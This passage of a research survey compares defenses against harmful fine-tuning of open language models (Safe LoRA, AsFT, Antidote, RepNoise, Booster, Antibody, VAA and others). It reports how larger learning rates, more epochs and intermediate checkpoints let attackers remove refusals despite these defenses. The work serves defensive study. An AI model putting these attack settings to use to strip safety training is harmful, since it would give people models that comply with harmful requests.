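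In Lee and colleagues' experiments, projection restored refusals partly by changing the update's direction and partly by shrinking it, which moved the weights most of the way back to their starting values. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 100 harmful examples at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴, which eliminated its refusals. After a five-epoch run that adapted all seven kinds of weight matrix in each layer, projecting every matrix restored refusals to 88–96% but left at most 17% of the update's length. Shrinking the original update to the same length without changing its direction restored refusals to 48–78%. After a three-epoch run that adapted only the attention matrices, the figures were 80–94% with projection and 28–70% with shrinking.

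The threshold mattered even more. At τ = 0.7, which leaves more of the update in place, refusals in the three-epoch run recovered to only 6–12%. These models were trained only on harmful data, so the tests don't show how much of what a model learns from an ordinary task would survive such a heavy correction.

SaLoRA uses a related idea but protects activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. It records a layer's outputs on a small set of harmful prompts and finds the main directions in which they lie. If the columns of U hold those directions, the layer's output for an input x becomes

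Wx + (I − UUᵀ)BAx

This formula leaves out LoRA's scaling constant. The matrix in brackets stops LoRA from adding anything along the protected directions, whatever the input. But training also changes earlier layers, which changes x, so Wx can still shift along those directions. Protecting every layer separately therefore doesn't guarantee that the whole model will behave the same way.

### Penalizing updates off the alignment direction

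Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, apply the pressure during training. They start from the same difference V between the chat and base models, which they call the alignment direction. With C as the projection onto it, the loss becomes

L = L_task + λ‖(I − C)ΔW‖₂

where ΔW is the change in the weights so far and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The model can move freely along the alignment direction but pays for moving in any other.

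Yang and colleagues justify this by measuring how far the safety basin extends in different directions. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, it extended 13 times as far along the alignment direction as along the direction of harmful fine-tuning, and in Gemma-2-9B about 67 times as far. Harmful updates were also almost at right angles to the alignment direction, with an average cosine of 0.0006.

The standard test of AsFT used LoRA with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of eight. Training ran for ten epochs on 1,000 examples, or 1,250 steps. 10% of the examples were harmful, and the ordinary task was sorting news articles by topic. After ordinary fine-tuning, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave unsafe answers to 17.6% of harmful requests, compared with 5.6% with Safe LoRA and 4.0% with AsFT. AsFT matched the 84.3% task accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning, while Safe LoRA scored 81.2%. When harmful examples made up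 20% of the data, the unsafe-answer rates rose to 46.8% without a defense, 20.0% with Safe LoRA and 6.0% with AsFT.

Yang and colleagues also varied λ, the number of examples and the learning rate. Values of λ from 0.1 to 10 gave a good balance of safety and accuracy, but higher values reduced accuracy. AsFT kept harmfulness low over a wider range of learning rates than SafeInstr and BEA, two defenses that add safety examples to the training data. That comparison did not include Safe LoRA. They report no sweep over the number of epochs.

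These are good results, but they may depend less on the alignment direction than the method's name suggests. Treated as one long vector, V had an average cosine of 0.0085 with random directions, which is within half a degree of a right angle. If an update is that close to perpendicular, removing the part along V leaves more than 99.99% of its length. The penalty then falls on almost any movement away from the released weights, much as a general penalty on distance would. In one ablation, Yang and colleagues penalized movement along the alignment direction instead, and harmfulness stayed high at every λ. That fits their explanation, but we would also expect it from a penalty on a negligible part of the update. Their comparisons don't include a plain penalty on the size of ΔW, which would help to decide between the two explanations.

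The settings in these tests differ widely:

| Test | Learning rate | Epochs | Training data | What the researchers varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing weights (Wei and colleagues) | Not stated | Not stated | 10–100 Alpaca examples | Number of examples, share frozen |
| Freezing layers (Lee and colleagues) | 2 × 10⁻⁴ (LoRA), 2 × 10⁻⁵ (full) | 3 | 5–100 examples, some or all harmful | Number and share of harmful examples, layers frozen |
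| Safe LoRA-style projection (Lee and colleagues) | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 3 or 5 | 100 harmful examples | Threshold τ, matrices adapted |
| AsFT (Yang and colleagues) | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 10 | 1,000 examples, 10% harmful | λ, number of examples, harmful share, learning rate |

### Why protection can hold early and fail later

A short calculation shows why a defense might work for small changes and then give way. Let s(w) be a safety loss, which rises as the model becomes less likely to refuse, and let δ be the total displacement of the weights. For small displacements,

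s(w + δ) ≈ s(w) + gᵀδ + ½δᵀHδ

Here g is the gradient of the safety loss, and H is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, which describes its curvature. When the displacement δ doubles, the first-order term gᵀδ doubles, while the curvature term quadruples because it contains δ twice.

A defense that projects out the gradient direction makes the first-order term gᵀδ zero, but it leaves the curvature in all the other directions. The curvature term is tiny while the model stays close to its starting point, so the defense seems to have solved the problem.

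Suppose a model has just two weights. Its safety loss has a slope of 2 along the first weight, and no slope but a curvature of 10 along the second. The model starts complying with harmful requests once the safety loss has risen by more than 0.5. If training moves both weights by x, the loss rises by 2x + 5x². A defense that freezes the first weight removes the 2x term.

| Movement of each weight | Rise without the defense | Rise with the first weight frozen |
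|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | 1.60 | 0.80 |

The three rows use the same defense and differ only in how far training moved the model. In the first row, neither model complies, so the defense looks unnecessary. In the second, only the undefended model complies, so the defense looks excellent, and in the third, both models comply.

With Adam and full fine-tuning, doubling the learning rate would move a test down about one row. With LoRA, the same doubling can make the change in the full weight matrix up to four times as large, which would multiply the curvature term by up to 16.

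A defender could instead protect the directions with the most curvature rather than the steepest slope. This makes more sense for a well-trained model, whose safety loss may be near a minimum, where the slope is almost zero and curvature causes most of the increase in loss. But the curvature that remains in unprotected directions still causes harm that grows with the square of the distance the weights move. In the example, reducing the curvature from 10 to 1 would let the second weight move only about 3.2 times as far before the model complied. A tenfold increase in learning rate could increase the distance it moves by more than that.

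The expansion is only a local approximation. Far from the released weights, the slope and curvature change, and the directions that matter may change too.

### The alignment-collapse argument

The calculation above concerns damage from directions that a defense leaves open. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that fine-tuning can also turn toward the sensitive directions themselves, even if it starts out moving at right angles to them.

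They find those directions with the Fisher information matrix, F, which measures how sharply a model's output probabilities change as its weights move. They calculate it on examples of safe behavior. Writing P for the projection onto the most sensitive directions and g now for the gradient of the *fine-tuning* loss, they set three conditions:

- A small number of directions account for nearly all the sensitivity. Each has an eigenvalue of F of at least λ, and the remaining eigenvalues add up to at most a small number ε.
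- The fine-tuning gradient initially has almost no component along those directions: ‖Pg‖ ≤ ε.
- The curvature of the fine-tuning loss turns the gradient toward them: ‖F^½P(∇g)g‖ ≥ γ, where ∇g is the matrix of second derivatives of that loss.

A two-dimensional example illustrates the last condition, called curvature coupling. Let x be a harmless direction and y a sensitive one, and let the fine-tuning loss be x + xy. At the starting point, (0, 0), the gradient is (1, 0), so training initially moves only along x. After a short time t, x is about −t. The slope along y equals x, so it is no longer zero, and training has pushed y up to about t²/2.

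In general, the path begins as

w(t) − w(0) = −tg + (t²/2)(∇g)g + …

The second condition means that the first term contributes almost nothing along the sensitive directions. The third condition means that the second term does contribute, so movement along them grows as t². The safety loss grows as the square of that movement, so it grows as t⁴, with a leading term of at least γ²t⁴/8. If fine-tuning pointed toward the sensitive directions from the start, the loss would start growing sooner, but only as t².

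For plain gradient descent, t corresponds to the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. Under a fourth-power law, doubling either one would multiply the safety loss by 16. Springer and colleagues use this to explain why refusals can seem stable and then disappear quickly. But their safety loss measures the drop in the average log-probability of safe answers, and the rate of harmful answers may not follow the same curve.

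The proof assumes that the original model already matches the ideal safe answers exactly, though an appendix replaces this with a weaker local condition. It also assumes smooth losses and gradient flow, an idealized form of training with infinitely small steps and no batches, Adam or learning-rate schedule. The proof applies only to a short period of training near the released weights.

The last step of the proof also has a gap, because it subtracts an error that could be as large as a constant times t³. At t = 0.1, t³ is ten times t⁴, and the ratio grows as t shrinks. Without a further limit on that error, the stated bounds don't establish the final result's claim of fourth-power growth at the very start of training. The basic mechanism, in which the gradient turns toward sensitive directions, doesn't depend on this step.

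The experiments partly support this account. Springer and colleagues used 100 safe answers to estimate F for a language model's weight matrices and found that a few directions did dominate. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets and measured how much each update overlapped with the sensitive directions. With full fine-tuning, models whose updates overlapped more were generally more harmful. One exception was a set of 100 Alpaca examples that earlier researchers had selected because they damage safety. Fine-tuning on this set raised Llama's harmfulness from 1.11 to 3.70 on a five-point scale, but the overlap was hard to distinguish from that of benign data.

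The overlap score didn't clearly work with LoRA. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA introduces new dominant directions that the original F doesn't capture. The learning rate may also have affected the comparison, because they used the same rate for LoRA and full fine-tuning (5 × 10⁻⁵ for Llama and 10⁻⁴ for Qwen), although LoRA usually needs a rate about ten times as high. They ran LoRA for three epochs and full fine-tuning for one. After LoRA training on the selected Alpaca examples, Llama's harmfulness was 1.18, and on two benign datasets it was 1.10, slightly below the original model's. LoRA training on risky financial advice raised harmfulness to 4.71, so the rate wasn't too low to do damage in every case.

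None of these experiments tests the growth law or any defense. The researchers measured models after fine-tuning, not at a series of points during it, and didn't estimate γ because the necessary second derivatives required too much computation.

### Defenses that act at every step or after training

That last omission matters because Springer and colleagues present their theory as a reason why projection and similar defenses fail, but their theorems describe undefended training. In the two-dimensional example, if a defense sets the y-component of every update to zero, y stays at zero for the entire run, however strongly the gradient turns toward it. The proof shows that starting at right angles to the sensitive directions isn't enough, but not that a defense will fail if it keeps updates at right angles to them throughout training.

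It also does not cover methods that recompute the protected subspace as training proceeds. Springer and colleagues make an exception for projections that are "continuously updated", and recommend that future defenses track the sensitive directions as they change. An appendix allows those directions to rotate and shows that the growth law still holds if the coupling is strong enough, but it only considers training without a defense. It is not known whether recomputing the subspace would work in practice. Doing so would require repeated measurements on safety data during fine-tuning, and even perfect tracking would leave the curvature in unprotected directions.

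Layer freezing and AsFT both constrain every update, not just the first. AsFT's penalty also grows with the distance the model has moved. In principle, the model settles where the penalty's gradient balances the task's, and a higher learning rate would mainly get it there sooner, which could explain why AsFT tolerated a range of rates. But the frozen layers and the alignment direction are both based on the model before fine-tuning, so if the important directions change during training, these methods keep protecting the old ones.

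Projecting the gradient can also fail to protect a direction if the optimizer then rescales the result. Suppose the protected direction is (1, 2) and a method projects the gradient to (2, −1), which is at right angles to it. Adam rescales each weight's update separately, so its first step is proportional to (1, −1), which again has a component along (1, 2). The method therefore has to project the update after Adam has rescaled it. Freezing whole layers or individual weights avoids the problem because frozen weights receive no update.

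Safe LoRA answers the collapse argument differently. It edits the total weight change after training, so the path the model took doesn't matter. The size and structure of that change still matter, as Lee and colleagues found with another post-training repair. They removed the two strongest directions from each LoRA update in Llama-3.1-8B models trained on 100 harmful examples at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴.

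| Epochs | Average size of update | Refusals after repair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 85% |
| 2 | 0.32 | 79% |
| 3 | 0.47 | 71% |
| 5 | 0.61 | 41% |
| 8 | 0.70 | 34% |

This repair would have looked fairly successful if tested only after one epoch. After eight epochs, with the same model, data and learning rate, it restored only about a third of refusals.

Yang and colleagues provide the best direct comparison between correcting a model throughout training, as AsFT does, and correcting it afterwards, as Safe LoRA does. They increased the dataset from 500 to 2,500 examples while keeping ten epochs, so the number of steps rose from about 625 to 3,125. Safe LoRA's harmfulness score rose from 2.8% to 8.8%, while AsFT's was 4.0% with both the smallest and the largest dataset and never higher in between. This is some evidence that continuous correction preserves safety better in longer runs. But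 the undefended model scored 12.4% with both of those datasets, so the extra training had not made the attack stronger.

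## Defenses under higher learning rates and more epochs

One way to test a defense is to run a sweep, gradually increasing the learning rate or number of epochs until an undefended model stops refusing harmful requests, and then check whether a defended model stops too. Huang and colleagues ran the first systematic test of this kind in August 2024, on Vaccine, RepNoise, Lisa and LDIFS. They concluded that all four need a small learning rate and few epochs, although users often need more training than that to learn their tasks. As a remedy they proposed Antidote, which prunes the model after fine-tuning without using the fine-tuning settings. They made the same claim when the paper appeared at ICML in 2025.

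### The Antidote experiments

Huang and colleagues started from the base version of Llama-2-7B, which has no safety training, and used 5,000 examples to teach it to refuse. They then fine-tuned it with LoRA on another 5,000 examples, a fifth of them harmful and the rest from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The appendix gives the "learning rate" as 5, which appears to be a misprint and is probably the batch size. If so, a run of 20 epochs took 20,000 steps.

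One sweep varied the learning rate with training fixed at 20 epochs, and the other varied the number of epochs at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴. The first number in each cell below is the percentage of 1,000 harmful requests whose answers a moderation model flagged as unsafe. The second is the percentage of math problems solved.

| Defense (20 epochs) | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
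| None | 52.8 / 4.3 | 70.3 / 14.0 | 80.1 / 23.1 | 77.8 / 21.9 | 79.8 / 23.3 |
| RepNoise | 52.5 / 4.8 | 70.1 / 12.6 | 79.0 / 24.9 | 80.2 / 23.5 | 75.5 / 24.7 |
| Vaccine | 46.5 / 1.8 | 66.0 / 10.9 | 79.4 / 25.5 | 80.6 / 24.2 | 77.5 / 25.8 |
| Lisa | 52.3 / 4.0 | 55.0 / 5.7 | 64.4 / 13.6 | 73.2 / 21.9 | 77.3 / 24.7 |
| LDIFS | 53.2 / 4.0 | 56.1 / 4.8 | 59.0 / 5.4 | 68.5 / 6.1 | 78.5 / 14.1 |
| Antidote | 53.5 / 4.1 | 61.8 / 11.2 | 65.6 / 17.5 | 65.3 / 16.1 | 68.8 / 20.4 |

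| Defense (rate 10⁻⁴) | 1 epoch | 5 epochs | 10 epochs | 20 epochs | 40 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5 / 21.0 | 78.9 / 25.8 | 79.9 / 26.5 | 77.8 / 21.9 | 78.7 / 24.6 |
| RepNoise | 76.3 / 19.7 | 79.5 / 26.2 | 79.0 / 26.1 | 80.2 / 23.5 | 80.8 / 22.7 |
| Vaccine | 75.8 / 20.4 | 82.1 / 26.0 | 79.6 / 25.1 | 80.6 / 24.2 | 80.4 / 22.6 |
| Lisa | 55.4 / 4.5 | 54.8 / 4.5 | 71.5 / 21.7 | 73.2 / 21.9 | 75.0 / 24.4 |
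| LDIFS | 56.7 / 4.9 | 61.5 / 5.0 | 64.9 / 5.7 | 68.5 / 6.1 | 72.4 / 6.1 |
| Antidote | 61.5 / 13.6 | 66.8 / 17.8 | 66.6 / 19.8 | 65.3 / 16.1 | 63.6 / 13.9 |

Some percentages in the paper's text don't match its tables. Huang and colleagues write that Antidote lowers average harmfulness across the five learning rates by 6.56 points and accuracy by 0.38 points, but the averages in the table show drops of 9.16 and 3.46 points. The tables also omit the spread across random seeds, so differences of a point or two mean little.

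### Low harm where the model learned little

At a learning rate of 10⁻⁷, the undefended model scored 52.8% for harm, compared with 80.1% at 10⁻⁵. But it solved only 4.3% of the math problems, so its harm score was lower only because fine-tuning had barely changed it. Four of the five defenses scored within a percentage point of the undefended model. The fifth, Vaccine, had a lower harm score (46.5%) but also solved fewer math problems (1.8%).

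This column also suggests that the model wasn't very safe to begin with. If fine-tuning at 10⁻⁷ left it almost unchanged, the starting model already gave unsafe answers to about half the harmful requests. Even a perfect defense would probably have scored around 50%, only about 27 points from the worst undefended result.

RepNoise and Vaccine hardly protected the model at any learning rate at which it learned much math. At 10⁻⁶, the model with RepNoise was 0.2 points safer than the undefended model, and the model with Vaccine was 4.3 points safer but scored 3.1 points lower on math. At 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴, both were within three points of the undefended model. This test doesn't really show that a high learning rate broke these defenses, because they had so little effect at lower rates.

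We can learn even less about the defenses from the epoch sweep, since a single epoch at 10⁻⁴ had already pushed the undefended model to 76.5%. A sweep over epochs at 10⁻⁶ would have been more useful. The undefended model was only partly damaged at that rate, so the sweep could have detected a defense that only slowed the damage.

The results for Lisa fit the conclusion of Huang and colleagues better. After five epochs at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, the model trained with Lisa had a harm score of 54.8%, 24 points below the undefended model, but it solved only 4.5% of the math problems. After ten epochs it solved 21.7%, and its harm score had risen to 71.5%. Most of the apparent protection disappeared between five and ten epochs, as the model learned its task. Some protection remained at 20 epochs, when both models solved 21.9% of the problems and the harm score was 4.6 points lower with Lisa.

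LDIFS stayed safer mainly where it learned almost nothing. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, it never solved more than 6.1% of the math problems, even after 40 epochs, yet its harmfulness score rose from 56.7% to 72.4%. Its penalty seems to have limited math learning more than harmfulness. At 10⁻³, it solved 14.1% of the problems, with a harmfulness score of 78.5%. The undefended model solved 14.0% at 10⁻⁶ with a harmfulness score of 70.3%, so a user could have had a safer model at about the same accuracy by using a lower learning rate and no defense.

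LDIFS shows a similar pattern on two of the three models used to compare defenses in *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough* (2025). On the first, LDIFS cut harmfulness from 19.5% to 4.1%, but task accuracy fell from 41.2% to 16.7%. On the second, harmfulness fell from 26.1% to 2.9% and accuracy from 56.8% to 36.2%. On the third, harmfulness fell only slightly, from 11.3% to 9.3%, but accuracy rose from 60.0% to 63.9%, so LDIFS does not always impair learning.

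Huang and colleagues argue that the defenses fail because a high learning rate or a long run moves the model too far, even with the penalties in Lisa and LDIFS. That is plausible, but they kept each defense at one strength throughout the sweep. For LDIFS, they chose the penalty from five values between 0.00001 and 0.1. A provider who knew that a customer needed a learning rate of 10⁻³ could choose a different penalty for that rate, and the tables don't show how well that would work.

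### How far Antidote escapes the problem

Harmfulness varied less with Antidote than with the other defenses. It stayed between 61.8% and 68.8% at learning rates from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³, and fell slightly from 10 to 40 epochs. At a score of about 65%, the model still gave unsafe answers to roughly two-thirds of harmful requests. If the starting model scored near 53%, Antidote reversed about half the damage at the default settings.

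Antidote's pruning also reduced accuracy. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, it lowered the share of problems solved from 21.9% to 16.1% after 20 epochs, and from 24.6% to 13.9% after 40. Longer training thus changed harmfulness fairly little but increased the accuracy lost to pruning. A fairer comparison uses models with similar accuracy, such as Antidote at 10⁻³, which solved 20.4% of problems, and the undefended model after one epoch at 10⁻⁴, which solved 21.0%. Antidote was still 7.7 points safer, though its advantage was smaller than the 12.5 points at the default settings.

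To choose which weights to remove, Antidote computes an importance score on harmful requests and answers. For weight number j, the score is

importance = |wⱼ| × (average size of the input that wⱼ multiplies)

A weight scores highly if it is large and usually receives a strong signal. The fraction of weights removed is set separately, and raising it lowered both harmfulness and accuracy on film reviews. Removing 1% of the weights left harmfulness at 73.6% and accuracy at 94.95%, removing 10% gave 64.6% and 93.35%, and removing 25% gave 57.0% and 80.05%. Huang and colleagues state a default of 20%, but their main film-review results are identical to those listed for 10%. For GSM8K they used 5%. Antidote can be applied without knowing the learning rate, but its user still has to decide how much accuracy to give up.

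Huang and colleagues reason that fine-tuning creates "harmful parameters" and that deleting them restores the model, however they arose. Their ablations only weakly support this. When they computed the pruning scores on harmless task data instead of harmful text, average harmfulness rose only slightly, from 67.35% to 68.48%. The undefended average for the same four mixtures in the main film-review table is 78.8%, so pruning without harmful text kept about nine-tenths of the benefit. In another test, they ignored the inputs and removed the largest weights. Harmfulness was then 72.1%, compared with 69.3% when they used 1,000 harmful examples.

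Much of Antidote's effect may therefore come from disrupting the fine-tuned model in general. That would explain why the effect is steady across learning rates and why Antidote also erases some of the model's math ability. *Panacea* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) offers related evidence. It describes adding purely random perturbations to a fine-tuned model as an "embarrassingly simple" remedy, then develops an optimized perturbation to replace the random one.

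Another measurement does support the original account. Huang and colleagues compared the model's internal activations on refusal examples before and after fine-tuning. With the other defenses, the activations drifted farther as the learning rate or the number of epochs increased, but after Antidote's pruning the drift stayed small. Pruning seems to move the model back toward its earlier state on those examples, even if it doesn't identify uniquely harmful weights.

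### RepNoise in its own tests

RepNoise performed much better in the paper that introduced it than in these tables. Rosati and colleagues trained Llama-2-7b-chat only on harmful questions and answers, using 1,000 or 10,000 examples and three learning rates. The scores below are a classifier's average rating of harm, from 0 to 1. Before the attack, each model scored 0.05.

| Defense | 3 × 10⁻⁵, 1,000 | 3 × 10⁻⁵, 10,000 | 6 × 10⁻⁵, 1,000 | 6 × 10⁻⁵, 10,000 | 8 × 10⁻⁵, 1,000 | 8 × 10⁻⁵, 10,000 |
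|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Vaccine | 0.28 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Security Vectors | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| RepNoise | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

Vaccine looks moderately useful in the first column but makes almost no difference in any other. Doubling the learning rate with 1,000 examples made it about as ineffective as using 10,000 examples at the original rate.

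Security Vectors is a defense for someone who controls the fine-tuning. It trains a LoRA adapter on harmful data beforehand and keeps that adapter frozen in place while the rest of the model trains. At a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, the lowest tested, adding more data raised the harmfulness score only from 0.07 to 0.08. At 8 × 10⁻⁵ with 1,000 examples, the score reached 0.52. Testing the defense only by adding data at the lowest rate would have made it look robust.

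RepNoise passed all six tests. It also passed at all three rates when Rosati and colleagues trained the model for four epochs on 351 examples of toxic text. The defended model's toxicity score stayed at or below 0.07, while the undefended model's reached 0.74.

Rosati and colleagues explain their range of learning rates in an appendix. Below 3 × 10⁻⁵, their fine-tuning did not produce a harmful model even without a defense, so a test there would have been uninformative. At 5 × 10⁻⁴, the attacked models often wrote disfluent text. RepNoise failed at 3 × 10⁻⁴ with 10,000 examples, so an attacker could defeat it at a rate below the one where disfluent text became common. They also found that two random seeds led to different outcomes, so a single run near the edge of the protected range is not enough to establish whether the defense works there.

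The lower limit is specific to their runs, since a learning rate too low to do damage in a short run may do damage in a longer one. In the Antidote experiments, training for 20 epochs at only 10⁻⁶ raised the undefended model's harmfulness 17.5 points above its level at 10⁻⁷.

A control in the same study shows why testers need to check text quality as well as harm. Rosati and colleagues gave the same harmful training to a network with random starting weights, which had no language ability. After training on 10,000 examples, its harm scores were between 0.82 and 0.86, higher than the chat model's. The classifier was evidently responding to text that imitated the training examples.

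Learning rate can't fully explain why RepNoise did so well here and so badly in the Antidote study, since the rates in the two studies overlap and RepNoise gave almost no protection in the Antidote study even at 10⁻⁶. In that study, Huang and colleagues built their own refusing model, mixed harmful examples with math, and changed two of RepNoise's settings because the defaults made training unstable in their setup. Any of these could have weakened the defense. Independent reruns have since shown that RepNoise's results are also sensitive to details of the training code.

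### Antibody and Booster

Booster came out a month after Antidote and did better than the earlier defenses in its first tests. On GSM8K, averaged over four shares of harmful data, Huang and colleagues reported that Booster scored 11.5% for harmfulness and 18% for task accuracy, compared with 10.4% and 12.0% for Lisa and 27.6% and 15.6% for the undefended model. Booster's low harmfulness score therefore did not come from a failure to learn the task, which made it a stronger candidate for a sweep than Lisa or LDIFS.

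Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) ran that sweep in *Antibody*, comparing Booster with their new defense of the same name. The defense acts both before and during fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, it uses a penalty like Booster's so that the model starts in a region where harmful examples produce small gradients. Antibody adjusts the weight on this penalty at every step, whereas Booster keeps it fixed.

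During fine-tuning, Antibody gives each example in a batch its own weight. It compares how likely the model is to give the answer y in the training data with how likely it is to give a standard refusal:

r = log [ P(y | request) / P(refusal | request) ]

The example's weight is then exp(r/τ) divided by the sum of exp(r/τ) over all examples in the batch. The constant τ controls how much the weights differ, and Nguyen and colleagues set it to 1. If the model still tends to refuse a harmful request, r is negative and the example has little influence on the update.

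Suppose a batch has only two examples, a math problem with r = 2 and a harmful request with r = −3. The harmful example receives 0.7% of the weight. If the model drifts until both examples have r = 2, the harmful one receives half. The protection relies on the model's tendency to refuse, so once that tendency weakens, harmful examples gain influence and can weaken it further. Nguyen and colleagues anticipated this problem, so during safety training they also teach the model to keep refusing after a simulated harmful step of fixed size.

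Their default test fine-tuned Llama-2-7B with LoRA on 1,000 examples, of which 20% were harmful and the rest came from GSM8K. They used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and trained for 20 epochs with a batch size of 16, or about 1,250 steps per run. They averaged the results over three seeds.

| Defense | Harmful answers | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.9% | 10.9% |
| Vaccine | 23.6% | 11.7% |
| Lisa | 5.9% | 9.2% |
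| Booster | 9.1% | 16.3% |
| Antibody | 1.2% | 15.1% |

Both Booster and Antibody made the model safer and better at math than ordinary fine-tuning did. Nguyen and colleagues then varied the number of epochs and the learning rate separately. When they increased training from 10 to 100 epochs (roughly 600 to more than 6,000 steps), Booster's harmfulness rose substantially, while Antibody's stayed below 10%. Booster's harmfulness also rose quickly with the learning rate. Antibody's remained low until the rate reached 10⁻⁴, ten times the default, and then began to rise significantly.

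This result is much better than Booster's, and the rise at 10⁻⁴ fits the weakness in the weighting scheme, though Nguyen and colleagues don't test that explanation. The plots of the sweep show harmfulness but not task accuracy, and they include only these two defenses. Because the undefended model isn't plotted, readers can't tell how much of Booster's rise comes from the defense failing and how much comes from the attack becoming stronger regardless of the defense.

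Antibody did less well in another 100-epoch experiment in the same paper, in which Nguyen and colleagues trained on 700 examples from AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions. Its harm score was 24.2%, compared with 36.9% for Booster and 39.5% for no defense. Lisa's was 11.4%, less than half of Antibody's, with nearly the same task performance (57.6% against Antibody's 58.1%). This was a single run on different data, so training length may not explain why Antibody's harm score was higher than in the math run. But the result shows that Antibody's harm score won't necessarily stay below 10% on other tasks, as it did after 100 epochs of math.

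The comparison also favors Antibody in one respect. Booster acts only before release, while Antibody's weighting works only if whoever runs the fine-tuning applies it. An attacker who has downloaded the model can skip the weighting and face only Antibody's safety training. In the ablation, the first part of that training alone gave a harmfulness score of 13.0% at the default settings, but the published figures don't include the complete safety training without the weighting.

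### The same learning rate in different tests

The two GSM8K studies used the same model, learning rate (10⁻⁵), number of epochs (20) and share of harmful data (20%). Without a defense, harmfulness was 80.1% in the Antidote experiments and 23.9% in the Antibody experiments. The Antidote experiments used five times as many examples and, if the batch size really was five, about 16 times as many training steps. The studies also differed in LoRA rank (256 for Antidote, 32 for Antibody), in how they trained the model to refuse, and in their test questions.

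Nguyen and colleagues also changed the data. They note that the examples for safety training, attack and evaluation overlap in a collection of harmful examples used in several earlier studies, including those of RepNoise and Booster. A model tested on this collection may do well partly because it has already seen similar requests. To avoid this, they built three separate sets.

For these reasons, "robust up to 10⁻⁴" describes Antibody in one test. That learning rate limit doesn't carry over to a run with more data, another batch size or a different LoRA configuration.

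Even the ranking of defenses can change. At the default settings of Nguyen and colleagues, Booster was far safer than Vaccine. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), which proposes training a model against much longer simulated attacks, reports the opposite order. Both defenses failed at all three learning rates it tested, with attacks succeeding 66.4%, 69.6% and 69.0% of the time against Vaccine and 92.8%, 76.0% and 78.5% of the time against Booster. Because Booster's results varied by almost 17 percentage points, a test at only one of these rates could have made it look either somewhat worse or much worse than Vaccine.

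### Sweeps that a defense passes

Some defenses hold at every learning rate tested, but usually with a limitation. AsFT worked across a wider range of learning rates than two competing defenses, but only works if the person doing the fine-tuning applies its penalty. SpecDef works without that person's cooperation, but at the strength that held at every learning rate tested, it also blocked harmless training.

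VAA also passed one learning-rate sweep. Zloczower and colleagues tested it on the model Zephyr at three peak learning rates and recorded harmfulness no higher than 0.069. But even before the attack, the defended model was much less capable than the ordinary version, scoring 0.425 against 0.664.

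## Defenses under one fine-tuning run that continues

The VAA result comes from an experiment on what happens when an attacker keeps training. Zloczower and colleagues (May 2026) saved each model's weights at 21 points during one long run, so they could see when harmfulness rose and by how much.

### Six defenses, four models, three learning rates

The experiment used four open chat models: Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Zephyr-7B-β. Zloczower and colleagues built six defended versions of each model, one each with Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, Booster, CTRAP and SDD. These defenses cover three of their four templates for training objectives. VAA first runs a trial round of harmful fine-tuning to find which safety examples the model forgets. It then emphasizes those examples while training the model to withstand disturbances to its weights.

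The attack was their three-epoch LoRA run of 3,375 steps. It trained on 9,000 harmful requests with compliant answers from BeaverTails, a public dataset, with no ordinary data mixed in. Each defended model and its undefended original went through the attack once at each of three peak learning rates, 10⁻⁵, 3 × 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴, for a total of 84 runs, 72 of them on defended models.

At each of the 21 checkpoints, the model answered 1,000 harmful requests that it had not trained on. A small judge model, StrongREJECT, scored the harmfulness of each answer from 0 to 1. The capability score is the average accuracy on four sets of multiple-choice questions about general knowledge and common sense, with 600 questions in total. Including some extra runs on four other undefended models, the experiment produced just over two million answers to harmful requests, more than most research groups would want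 to generate for every new defense.

### How far harmfulness rose

All 72 defended models were more harmful at the end of training than at release. Harmfulness rose by 0.372 on average, with individual increases ranging from 0.022 to 0.520. In most runs, it rose during the first epoch, as it did in the undefended model.

The defenses did worst on Llama-3.1. At the highest learning rate, the six defended versions finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model finished at 0.528. A gap of at most 0.013 is too small to matter, and with one run per defense, we can't use these results to rank the defenses.

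Elsewhere the results varied a good deal. The table gives four examples, all at the highest learning rate.

| Defense and model | Harmfulness | Capability, release → end |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama-2 | 0.013 → 0.393 | 0.451 → 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | 0.028 → 0.521 | 0.574 → 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3 | peaked at 0.363, ended at 0.241 | 0.455 → 0.255 |
| VAA on Zephyr | never above 0.069 | 0.425 → 0.378 |

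Vaccine on Llama-2 is the clearest failure. The attacker's fine-tuned model was far more harmful than the released one and also scored higher on the multiple-choice tests.

CTRAP is meant to leave an attacker with a useless model. With this defense, Zephyr's capability fell by only 0.073 as harmfulness rose, so the attacker kept most of the model's capability.

Qwen3 with VAA was damaged much more, although VAA's designers intended it to keep a model refusing, not to make it collapse. Most of the test questions have four options, so the final capability score of 0.255 is about what random guessing would get. A model that damaged would be of little use to an attacker, even with a harmfulness score of 0.241. The intermediate checkpoints are useful here because they show that harmfulness was about 50% higher earlier in training. An attacker could have stopped at that point, and a test of the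 final weights alone would have missed it.

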